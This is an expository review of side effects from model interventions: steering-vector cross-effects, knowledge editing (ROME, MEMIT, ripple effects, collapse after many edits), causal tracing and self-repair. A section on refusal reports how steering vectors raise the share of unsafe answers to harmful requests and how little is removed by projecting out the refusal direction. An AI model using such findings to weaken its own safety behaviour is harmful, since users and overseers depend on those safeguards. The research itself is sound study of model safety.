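Ong and colleagues measured how steering toward each of their 67 behaviors affects all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts in six sets of 16, including ambiguous requests, coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful questions. For each steered behavior, they took four steps:

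1. Find the widest range of strengths over which the text stays coherent.
2. Generate four replies to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range.
3. Have a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviors.
4. For each prompt and each measured behavior, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength rises, and average the slopes over the prompts.

This took about 128,000 replies per model (67 behaviors × 96 prompts × 20 replies). The average slope is one entry of the *cross-effect matrix*:

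M_ij = (1/96) Σ_p slope_ijp

Row i is the steered behavior, column j is the measured one, and p is the prompt. Multiplying an entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score. For example, a slope of 10 over a range from −0.02 to 0.02 means a change of 0.4 points.

Ong and colleagues included a vector as a source of side effects only if it reliably changed the behavior it was meant to steer. This left 52, 52 and 47 steered behaviors in the three models, but they still measured all 67 as possible targets. They also set an entry to zero unless it passed a significance test corrected for the thousands of comparisons.

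Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs passed, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's four-point scale. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative when the model was steered toward explaining its policies clearly. Steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors in that model, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

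These effects are unlikely to be noise. The entries ranked similarly in matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86), and in a small control, steering along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The evidence is weaker that the scores measure the behaviors they are labeled with. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ranking matched the judge's closely enough to meet the study's own standard on only four.

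### One pattern behind most of the variation

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end of it, replies show more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and at the other they are punchy and minimal. To count how many patterns matter, Ong and colleagues put the measured behaviors on a common scale and computed

effective dimensions = (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴

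where σ_k is the strength of pattern k. Five equally strong patterns would give exactly 5. The three matrices scored between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling their entries.

These behaviors seem to move together because of steering itself, not because the judge treats elaborate replies as better at everything. In replies from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explained at most 10% of the variance. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the main pattern remained after a correction for the judge's usual response to length.

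Either overlap or propagation could explain why the side effects fall into a small number of patterns. The steering vectors could share a component for elaboration, or quite different vectors could trigger elaboration in later layers. Roughly half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the main pattern, including most of the effects on safety behaviors in the Gemma models.

### Side effects with opposite signs

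The signs of the effects are more informative. Among pairs of behaviors with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test of whole pairs confirmed the opposite signs in all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

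Any similarity measure has the same value for A and B as for B and A, so it must get one of the two signs wrong in each of these pairs. Similarity also predicted side effects poorly overall. Ong and colleagues fitted a line relating cosine similarity to side effects, then tested it on behaviors left out of the fit. Plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and a developer could not identify it without first measuring the side effects.

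Similarity between steering vectors therefore can't fully explain the side effects, but a broader kind of overlap still could. The direction that produces a behavior when added to the residual stream may differ from the one that indicates the behavior in ordinary text. The vector for thoroughness could overlap with the direction that indicates disclosed uncertainty, even if the vector for disclosed uncertainty doesn't overlap with the direction that indicates thoroughness. Side effects with opposite signs could then arise at the layer where the vector is added, without any contribution from later layers.

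### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also built a forecast that can separate these possibilities to some extent. It uses only ordinary replies, 1,288 to 2,039 per model, and works as follows for Gemma-3-4B:

1. Record the model's state at layer 16, where steering would take place, and at layer 20.
2. For each behavior j, train a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the state at layer 20.
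3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the state at layer 20 from the state at layer 16.
4. Multiply the steering vector v_i by W to estimate what the push will have become by layer 20.
5. Take the dot product with the probe, ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩. A positive result means that steering toward i should increase j, and a negative one that it should decrease it.

In the two-dimensional example, W turns A's vector into (1, 0.5). The probe for B is (0, 1), so the forecast for B is 0.5, or −0.5 in the opposite case.

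Leaving out W gives ⟨v_i, r_j⟩, a forecast based only on the overlap between the vector and the probe. The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a new steering vector. It covers only behaviors the probes could detect reliably. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
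| Cosine adjusted for the usual spread of activations | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Vector and probe, without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast, with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the real shift after steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Upper limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over plain cosine comes from replacing the second steering vector with a probe. Including later layers through W adds another 0.06 to 0.10. This supports propagation only modestly, and W covers just four or five layers.

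For the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the correct sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine had the correct sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast ranks side effects better than cosine does, but there is no clear evidence that it is better at predicting the sign of the effects it predicts to be largest.

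The forecast also predicts the size of effects poorly, because size depends mostly on the behavior. Some behaviors respond to almost any steering vector, so a developer who already had the matrix could find the largest effects more reliably by averaging each behavior's column. Of the five behaviors forecast to change most under a given vector, 25–34% were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 42–54% when the column averages were used instead.

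The probes appear to be the weak point. Using the real shift in the model's state instead of Wv_i barely helped. But when Ong and colleagues fitted new readouts to measured side effects instead of ordinary text, the correlation for new steering vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So by layer 20 the state already contains a good deal of information about the side effects. Probes trained on ordinary text miss much of it, perhaps because signs of a behavior often aren't its causes.

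### Overlap with the refusal direction

The strongest evidence for overlap concerns refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) steered six models with nine vectors each, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a preference for immediate rewards. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. The study measured how the share of unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests changed with steering strength.

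For each model they also found a refusal direction, the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They compared candidates from different layers and kept the one that controlled refusal best without distorting other answers. Steering vectors made the model safer when they pointed along this direction and less safe when they pointed against it.

Cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in the effect on safety in five of the six models when the requests specified the opening sentence of the answer. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%. With plainly worded requests, it explained between 61% and 92% in all six models.

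To test whether the overlap caused the effect, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction, r, out of each vector before adding it. The average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have nearly disappeared if overlap with r were the whole cause. In Qwen2.5-7B, for requests that dictated the first sentence of the answer, the average change fell from 13.5 to 11.2 percentage points.

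Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, or later layers may regenerate the refusal component after its removal, which would be propagation. Almost any steering vector may also change the answers to a few borderline requests, and removing r would not prevent that. A vector's similarity to r predicts its effect on safety much better than its component along r explains that effect.

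### Why the two studies disagree

Testing one target instead of 67 accounts for part of the disagreement. Behaviors differ in how readily they change, and cosine can't measure that. In the matrices from Ong and colleagues, the measured behavior alone explained 34–49% of the variance in the size of the effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as translating a word. The task alone explained 40–58% of the variance in whether a vector derived from one prompt format worked in another, and cosine added at most 1.1 percentage points.

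But Ong and colleagues also looked at refusal separately, and the two studies' results on it still conflict. Vectors more similar to their refusal vector should have made the models refuse more, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the uncertainty ranges rule out a correlation above 0.19 in any of the models. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B.

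| Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vectors compared | 9 | 46 |
| Layer steered | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless requests, chosen for its control over refusal | Prompts that call for strict refusal minus prompts that discourage it |
| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests | 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline-harmful |
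| Correlation with similarity | −0.96 with unsafe answers (plain requests) | −0.11 with strictness of refusal |

The nine vectors are a small sample, and they fell into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. A straight line can fit two groups very well, so the close fit is weak evidence about vectors in between. The result recurred across models, but the same nine traits were used each time, so the repetitions are not fully independent.

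The layer could also matter, because a vector added at layer 19 has fewer layers left to spread through. But a late layer can't be essential, since Li and colleagues found equally strong relationships in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which they steered about halfway through the models' layers.

The test prompts and the choice of refusal direction are probably more important. Most of the 96 prompts gave the model little reason to refuse, so a small change in the average refusal score could reflect general caution or unhelpfulness. Li and colleagues tested only requests that a safe model should refuse, and compared their vectors with a direction selected because it controlled whether the model refused. An easy check would be to repeat the analysis by Ong and colleagues with this direction, using only the 16 borderline-harmful prompts.

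How strongly similarity correlates with a vector's effects also depends on the range of similarities tested. *SteerCheck* (2026) compared 960 directions with one steering vector, after scaling them to disturb unrelated text equally. Their cosine similarity to the vector correlated at 0.785 with their effect on its target. But raising the cosine from 0 to 0.3 added 44% of the vector's full effect, while raising it from 0.3 to 1 added only another 27%. Vectors for different behaviors usually differ much less in their similarity to a target, so other influences can matter more. Raj tested 1,176 combinations of steered and measured behaviors and found a correlation of only 0.29 between cosine and the signed side effect, and almost no correlation between cosine and the side effect's size.

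If a steering vector has high cosine similarity with a direction known to control an important behavior, that is a good reason to test the behavior before using the vector, but low similarity is only weak evidence that the vector is safe.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

If overlap between steering vectors caused the side effects, a developer could prevent them by making the vectors perpendicular. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried this with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait, and a judge model rated the answers on all five traits, using a scale from 1 to 5.

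The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five steered traits. The last column uses whichever other trait changed most, ignoring the sign.

| Model | Vectors | Steered trait | Most affected other trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

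Making the steering vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effects only slightly. In Llama-3-8B, the average effect on the other traits was still about 2.2 points. The text also seemed to become less fluent, although Bhandari and colleagues took the fluency scores they compared it with from an earlier paper.

This is weaker evidence against overlap than it first appears, because the method moves all the vectors at once. If the vectors for A and B are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), the method turns each outward by 15° to make them 90° apart. But the new vector for A is still only 75° from the original vector for B, a cosine of 0.26. If the model represents B along the original direction, about half of the overlap remains.

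One of their other methods avoids this problem by adjusting the vectors one after another, making each new one perpendicular to the original vectors of all the traits before it. With this method, steering Llama-3-8B on extraversion changed neuroticism by 2.9 points, and steering it on neuroticism changed extraversion by 2.1. Whichever trait came first, one of these effects came from a vector perpendicular to the other trait's original vector, so overlap between the steering vectors can't explain that effect.

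Some of the drop in neuroticism may come from the judge, because outgoing answers may sound less anxious to it. The model may also have learned from human writing that outgoing people tend to be less anxious. If so, lower neuroticism is a downstream effect of extraversion, and no adjustment at the steering layer would reliably remove it.

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested steering with choices between two options, which depend less on a judge's impression. They used vectors for 20 behavioral patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, such as keeping things organized or taking financial risks. They tested each vector on its own pattern and on three others, chosen for high, medium and very low similarity, and measured how much the share of choices changed between steering down and steering up.

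| Vector used | Average cosine with the tested pattern (ignoring sign) | Shift in choices (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pattern's own | 1 | 77.9 |
| Most similar | 0.48 | 63.0 |
| Middling | 0.14 | 28.0 |
| Almost perpendicular | 0.01 | 42.8 |
| Random | About 0 | 9.1 |

The vectors most similar to a pattern's own vector had the largest side effects on that pattern, as expected if overlap causes side effects. But vectors almost perpendicular to it still moved choices by 42.8 points, more than moderately similar vectors did and far more than random ones. One weakness of the test is that option A always represented the same end of a pattern, so a vector that made the model favor the first option would look as if it affected every pattern. Trained vectors might have this bias even though the random ones didn't.

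Small overlaps do not always cause large side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model toward nervousness also made it seem more careless, as the positive correlation between the two vectors suggested, but this side effect was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. The result covers one pair of traits and uses different vectors, so it doesn't contradict the larger effects found elsewhere.

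Testing one direction at a time can also understate overlap. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes several families of steering vectors that change a model's self-reported willingness to take risks. Removing the directions of one other family from the risk-disposition vectors left 72% of their effect on average, but removing those of all the other families together left only 7%. Blocking the route the effect takes through the model left 38%. The same may be true of refusal. Removing one direction leaves most of the effect, but removing every direction involved might leave very little. The effect would still depend on the later layers that carry it to the output.

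## Editing one fact: spillover and missing consequences

An edit acts only on inputs that activate the affected neurons, so its side effects should be easier to contain than those of steering. But an edit can still change facts that should have stayed the same (*spillover*), or fail to change other facts that should have changed with the edited one (a missing ripple effect).

### How ROME rewrites a fact

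Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Needle" in "The Space Needle". The matrix turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

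1. Find the key k*. Run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v*. Search for a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer when the layer outputs it at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
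3. Change W so that k* retrieves v*, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions are most common among the keys in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

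The same formula shows how much of the edit leaks onto any other key k:

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of it that reaches k. The share is 1 when k = k*. If C is the identity matrix and the keys have length one, the share is the cosine between them, so a fact whose key has a cosine of 0.3 with k* receives 30% of the edit. The model's answer for that fact may still stay the same if the old answer scored far above the new one.

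With the real C, the edit affects common keys less and rare keys more than it would with the identity matrix. Suppose keys have two dimensions, ordinary text has nine times as much squared activation along the first as along the second, and k* = (0.6, 0.8). With the identity matrix, the key (1, 0) would receive 60% of the edit and the key (0, 1) would receive 80%. With C, they receive 10% and 118%. ROME is thus partly network-aware, since it explicitly limits the edit's total effect on other keys over ordinary text, but it doesn't limit the effect on any particular fact.

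Other facts about the same subject have no such protection. In "The Space Needle opened in", the model processes the name before the words that specify which fact is needed, so the key is nearly the same as in a prompt about the tower's location. The edit therefore applies almost in full to the prompt about the opening date, and only the choice of v* can keep that answer unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a set of nearly 22,000 false statements. The last column below gives the share of related subjects, such as other places in Seattle, for which the model still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new one.

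| Model | Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in reworded prompts | Nearby subjects still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

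A single ROME edit lowered the score on nearby subjects by only three or four points. But that score drops only when the new answer becomes more likely than the correct one, and it doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject.

### Why a perfectly local edit would still be wrong

If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also place the Colosseum in France, and its answer about what language people speak in Rome should probably change. An edit with no leakage would leave these answers unchanged and make the model contradict itself. Edits made with the ROME method don't even change the same fact stated in reverse. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

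*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test for such consequences. The examples below use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Nicholas's siblings now include Prince | Yes |
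| Combining the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | Yes |
| Combining the edit with a fact about another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas | Yes |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
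| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | No |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, scored best, probably because the model can then reason from the fact as it would from any other sentence it reads. Even this method missed many consequences.

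### Facts that share weights

Why do some consequences follow and others not? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that two facts change together when the model stores them in similar weights. They measured this with the *gradient* of each fact, which lists how the probability of the fact's answer responds to a small change in each weight:

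GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

If a small training update changes the weights by η∇P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the answer to x, then the probability of the answer to y changes by about η∇P(x)·∇P(y). Answers with similar gradients therefore become more or less probable together, whether or not the facts are logically related.

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, this similarity correlated with how well implied facts changed to match an edit, with correlations of up to 0.85. Part of that correlation may arise because the data fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits. The similarity showed no significant correlation for facts that were supposed to stay the same, so it did not help predict spillover.

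Qin and colleagues' failure cases are more informative than the correlation. After they changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language, its answers in the other language often stayed the same.

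Low similarity explains only the edits across languages well, though Qin and colleagues summarize all three cases that way. The negated sentence was very similar to the original, so it moved with the edit when it should have moved the other way. In the language question, the wrong answer was more similar to the edit than the right one. Shared weights can spread a change to related facts, but they don't ensure that those facts change in the logically correct way.

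### Predicting where an edit will spread

Spillover can reach facts with no obvious connection to the edit. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in a graph of about 30,000 facts and found that edits mostly disturbed facts the model represented similarly to the edited one. One ROME edit barely changed the model's perplexity on other facts, but after 50 edits scattered across the graph, perplexity had risen by about 670 to 1,020, depending on which facts they measured. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits together and spreads them over several layers, raised perplexity by at most about 4, even after 200 edits.

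Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, turned the same observation into a forecast. Their method, CLARE, runs the model on two facts before any edit, takes the state at the last token of each subject's name in one middle layer, and computes the cosine:

CLARE(x, y) = cos(h_x, h_y)

Tests of CLARE covered five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one per model. CLARE's ranking of the pairs correlated at 0.70 to 0.92 with how far the unedited fact shifted, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. CLARE also needs much less storage, because it keeps one short vector per fact, while gradient similarity keeps one number for every weight in the model.

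The leakage formula may explain why this works. Facts with similar states at a subject's name probably also have similar keys there, and the share of a ROME edit that reaches another key depends on how similar that key is to the edited one. Baser and colleagues themselves present the link only as a correlation.

The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts. For Llama 3, their layer comparison also gives lower correlations (0.62 to 0.71) than their main results (0.80 to 0.88) for what appears to be the same test. More importantly, CLARE predicts how far a fact will move, not whether it should. Baser and colleagues use "ripple effect" for unintended changes, whereas Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that ought to happen, and a high CLARE score could indicate either kind.

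The forecast is still useful for deciding what to test. Baser and colleagues applied it to 11,427 facts and linked every pair with a cosine above 0.7. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected different subjects. A developer who checked only other facts about Winslet would miss most of the places where an edit might spread.

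### Planning an edit together with its neighborhood

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures around the same edits. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the implied facts changed correctly, but the model's answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The second figure is far worse than ROME's result on nearby subjects, perhaps because many of these facts concern the edited subject itself.

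Methods that reduced one failure did not always reduce the other. AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to directions that a sample of other facts does not use, made more of the implied changes than ROME (66.8% vs. 60.5%) but also damaged more of the other facts (71.2% vs. 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did better than ROME on both measures (68.2% and 54.5%), so improving one does not require worsening the other.

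Huang and colleagues then designed a method that plans an edit and its consequences together. For each request, it uses logical rules to list the facts that should change, and it collects related facts that should not. It chooses a new value v_i for every fact i that should change by minimizing

Σ −log P(o_i | v_i) + α Σ (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ s_ij‖v_i − v_j‖²

The first term makes each value produce the right new answer, o_i. The second keeps each value close to its old value, more strictly when the fact's key resembles a protected fact's key (d_i is the largest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and any protected key). The third keeps two values close together when their keys are close (s_ij is large), because a matrix must change a great deal to return very different values for nearly identical keys. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, the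 method makes no edit.

The table shows results for Llama 3 after 839 requests, with refused requests counted in the scores.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier method on each measure | 99.2% | 63.1% | 58.7% |
| Full method | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Without the second term | 94.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Without the third term | 95.0% | 61.2% | 68.3% |
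| Without refusals | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

Removing the second term mainly increased spillover, and removing the third mainly caused edits to miss implied changes. Spillover and missed changes therefore respond to different controls, even though they share the same weights. The method rejected only 3.7% of requested edits, but allowing those edits lowered both ripple scores by about six points. A few bad edits may damage the ones around them, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

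The gains depend on knowing which facts should change. An audit of 200 requests from RippleEdits found that about 95% of the facts the method marked for change, and 97% of those it marked for protection, were marked correctly. The earlier methods received the same lists, so the lists alone don't explain the advantage. But logical rules are easier to write for siblings and capitals than for the consequences of a new law or a scientific discovery.

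### What happens after thousands of edits

An edited model will need more edits as the world changes, and the damage from each one adds up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the model lost the edited facts and basic language skills within about 2,000 edits. The model kept working when MEMIT made all 10,000 edits at once, so the number of edits can't fully explain the failure.

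The derived upper limits on how far the weights can grow after t edits depend on whether the editing method protects earlier edits. Methods that ignore earlier edits can add a change of similar size each time, so the total can grow in proportion to t. Methods that protect them make the t-th change smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the limit on the total grows like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. This sum grows like log t, which is only about 9 for 10,000 edits. These limits assume that individual edits stay bounded, which no longer holds once a model is close to collapse.

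Liu and colleagues removed even the slow growth by subtracting from each new edit what earlier edits had already added at its key. If the first edit has leaked onto the second fact, the second edit corrects for the leak instead of adding its full change on top. For a single layer, this gives the same weights as making all the edits at once, apart from rounding errors. The table shows results for this version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, using edits from CounterFact.

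| Edits | New answer given | Reworded prompts | Unrelated answers preserved | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

This prevents collapse but not spillover. Only about a tenth of the unrelated answers passed, even after the first 1,000 edits. Without the unedited model's score on the same test, it is hard to tell how much of this the editing caused, but the stable MMLU score doesn't show that other facts are intact.

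Editing can also damage a model's general abilities while the usual editing tests look normal. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than chance on MMLU, even though the edited facts were still 100% correct and the usual test of neighboring facts looked normal. AlphaEdit broke Qwen2.5-7B with its published settings, and MEMIT broke Mistral-7B but not Qwen.

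Anand also found damage in models that passed the MMLU test. He gave models questions about unedited facts, together with documents that matched or contradicted the models' stored knowledge. In one case, 1,000 edits made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. But the model became worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones. Its accuracy on questions with a mix of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%, and to 45.4% with MEMIT.

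Those documents conflicted on every question, so the drop in ordinary use would probably be smaller. The LoRA model had other damage too, since its perplexity on ordinary text had nearly tripled. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected how well the model's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones, so the damage comes from the content of the edits and not just their size.

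MEMIT's share of the damage also appeared only when its changes were combined. MEMIT edits five layers, and when Anand applied each layer's change alone, none had much effect, so testing the layers one at a time would have missed the problem. Leaving out any one of the five changes removed about half of the damage.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links collapse to the gradual disruption of a few dominant directions in the weight matrices by repeated edits. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' general ability through as many as 20,000 edits. A different approach is to train the model on background stories about the new fact and on questions that require several steps of reasoning. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports only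 a modest loss of earlier edits over five successive batches, and no loss on MMLU. This training is slower than a direct edit, but it gives the model practice in drawing consequences from the new fact.

### Locating a fact and editing it

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit with *causal tracing*, which looks for the states that carry a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its states.
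2. Run it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original state at one token and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Edits to those layers also worked best on average across many facts, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

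Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with edit success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

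Those percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for reworded prompts, neighboring facts and other editing methods. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

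Many layers may be able to store a given fact, even if only some do. Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the information passes during recall, which is not necessarily where an edit would work best.

Newer results mostly agree. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, so tracing may not give a stable answer even for a single fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) searched for the best layer by trial and error in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. One fixed layer per model and dataset usually worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On the hardest dataset for Gemma, 85% of edits succeeded at the fixed layer, 93% at the best layer for each fact, and 68%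 at the layer identified by tracing.

Datta and colleagues found that tracing still beat choosing a layer at random, and their own gradient-based method improved the overall score on GPT-2 XL by only about 2% over tracing. How well tracing predicts edit success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and edit success correlated at 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but at only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing can suggest a region to try first, but a developer still has to test edits there.

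### The comparison with drugs

A ROME edit also changes other facts, in proportion to how closely their keys match the edited fact's key. This spillover resembles off-target binding, in which a drug binds other proteins whose binding sites resemble its target's. The collapse after many edits is more like a drug building up in the body until the total is harmful, even though each dose is tolerable.

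The comparison with drugs fits the localization results less well, because editing a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact usually works, while a drug aimed at a protein that doesn't drive the disease fails.

Missing consequences have no close counterpart in pharmacology. When a drug blocks an enzyme, the cell automatically makes less of whatever depends on that enzyme. A model, however, may store its answer about the Colosseum separately from where Rome is, so editing Rome's location may leave that answer unchanged. The only reason it should change is that the two facts are logically connected, and a cell has no equivalent standard of consistency. A more selective drug generally has fewer off-target effects and keeps its full benefit, but a more selective edit may prevent the necessary consequences along with the spillover.

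## How models compensate for a removed part

When a researcher removes an attention head that helps produce an answer, later parts of the model often make up much of the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. Similarly, BRAF inhibitors often fail in colorectal cancer because the cell restores the signal that the drug blocks. Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network, while the weights and the text stay fixed. A model can also recover as it generates more of its answer, or through further training, which changes the weights.

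### Direct and total effects

A model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to a token's logit (apart from a final rescaling). This amount is the component's *direct effect*. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when a researcher removes the component and lets all later layers recompute their outputs.

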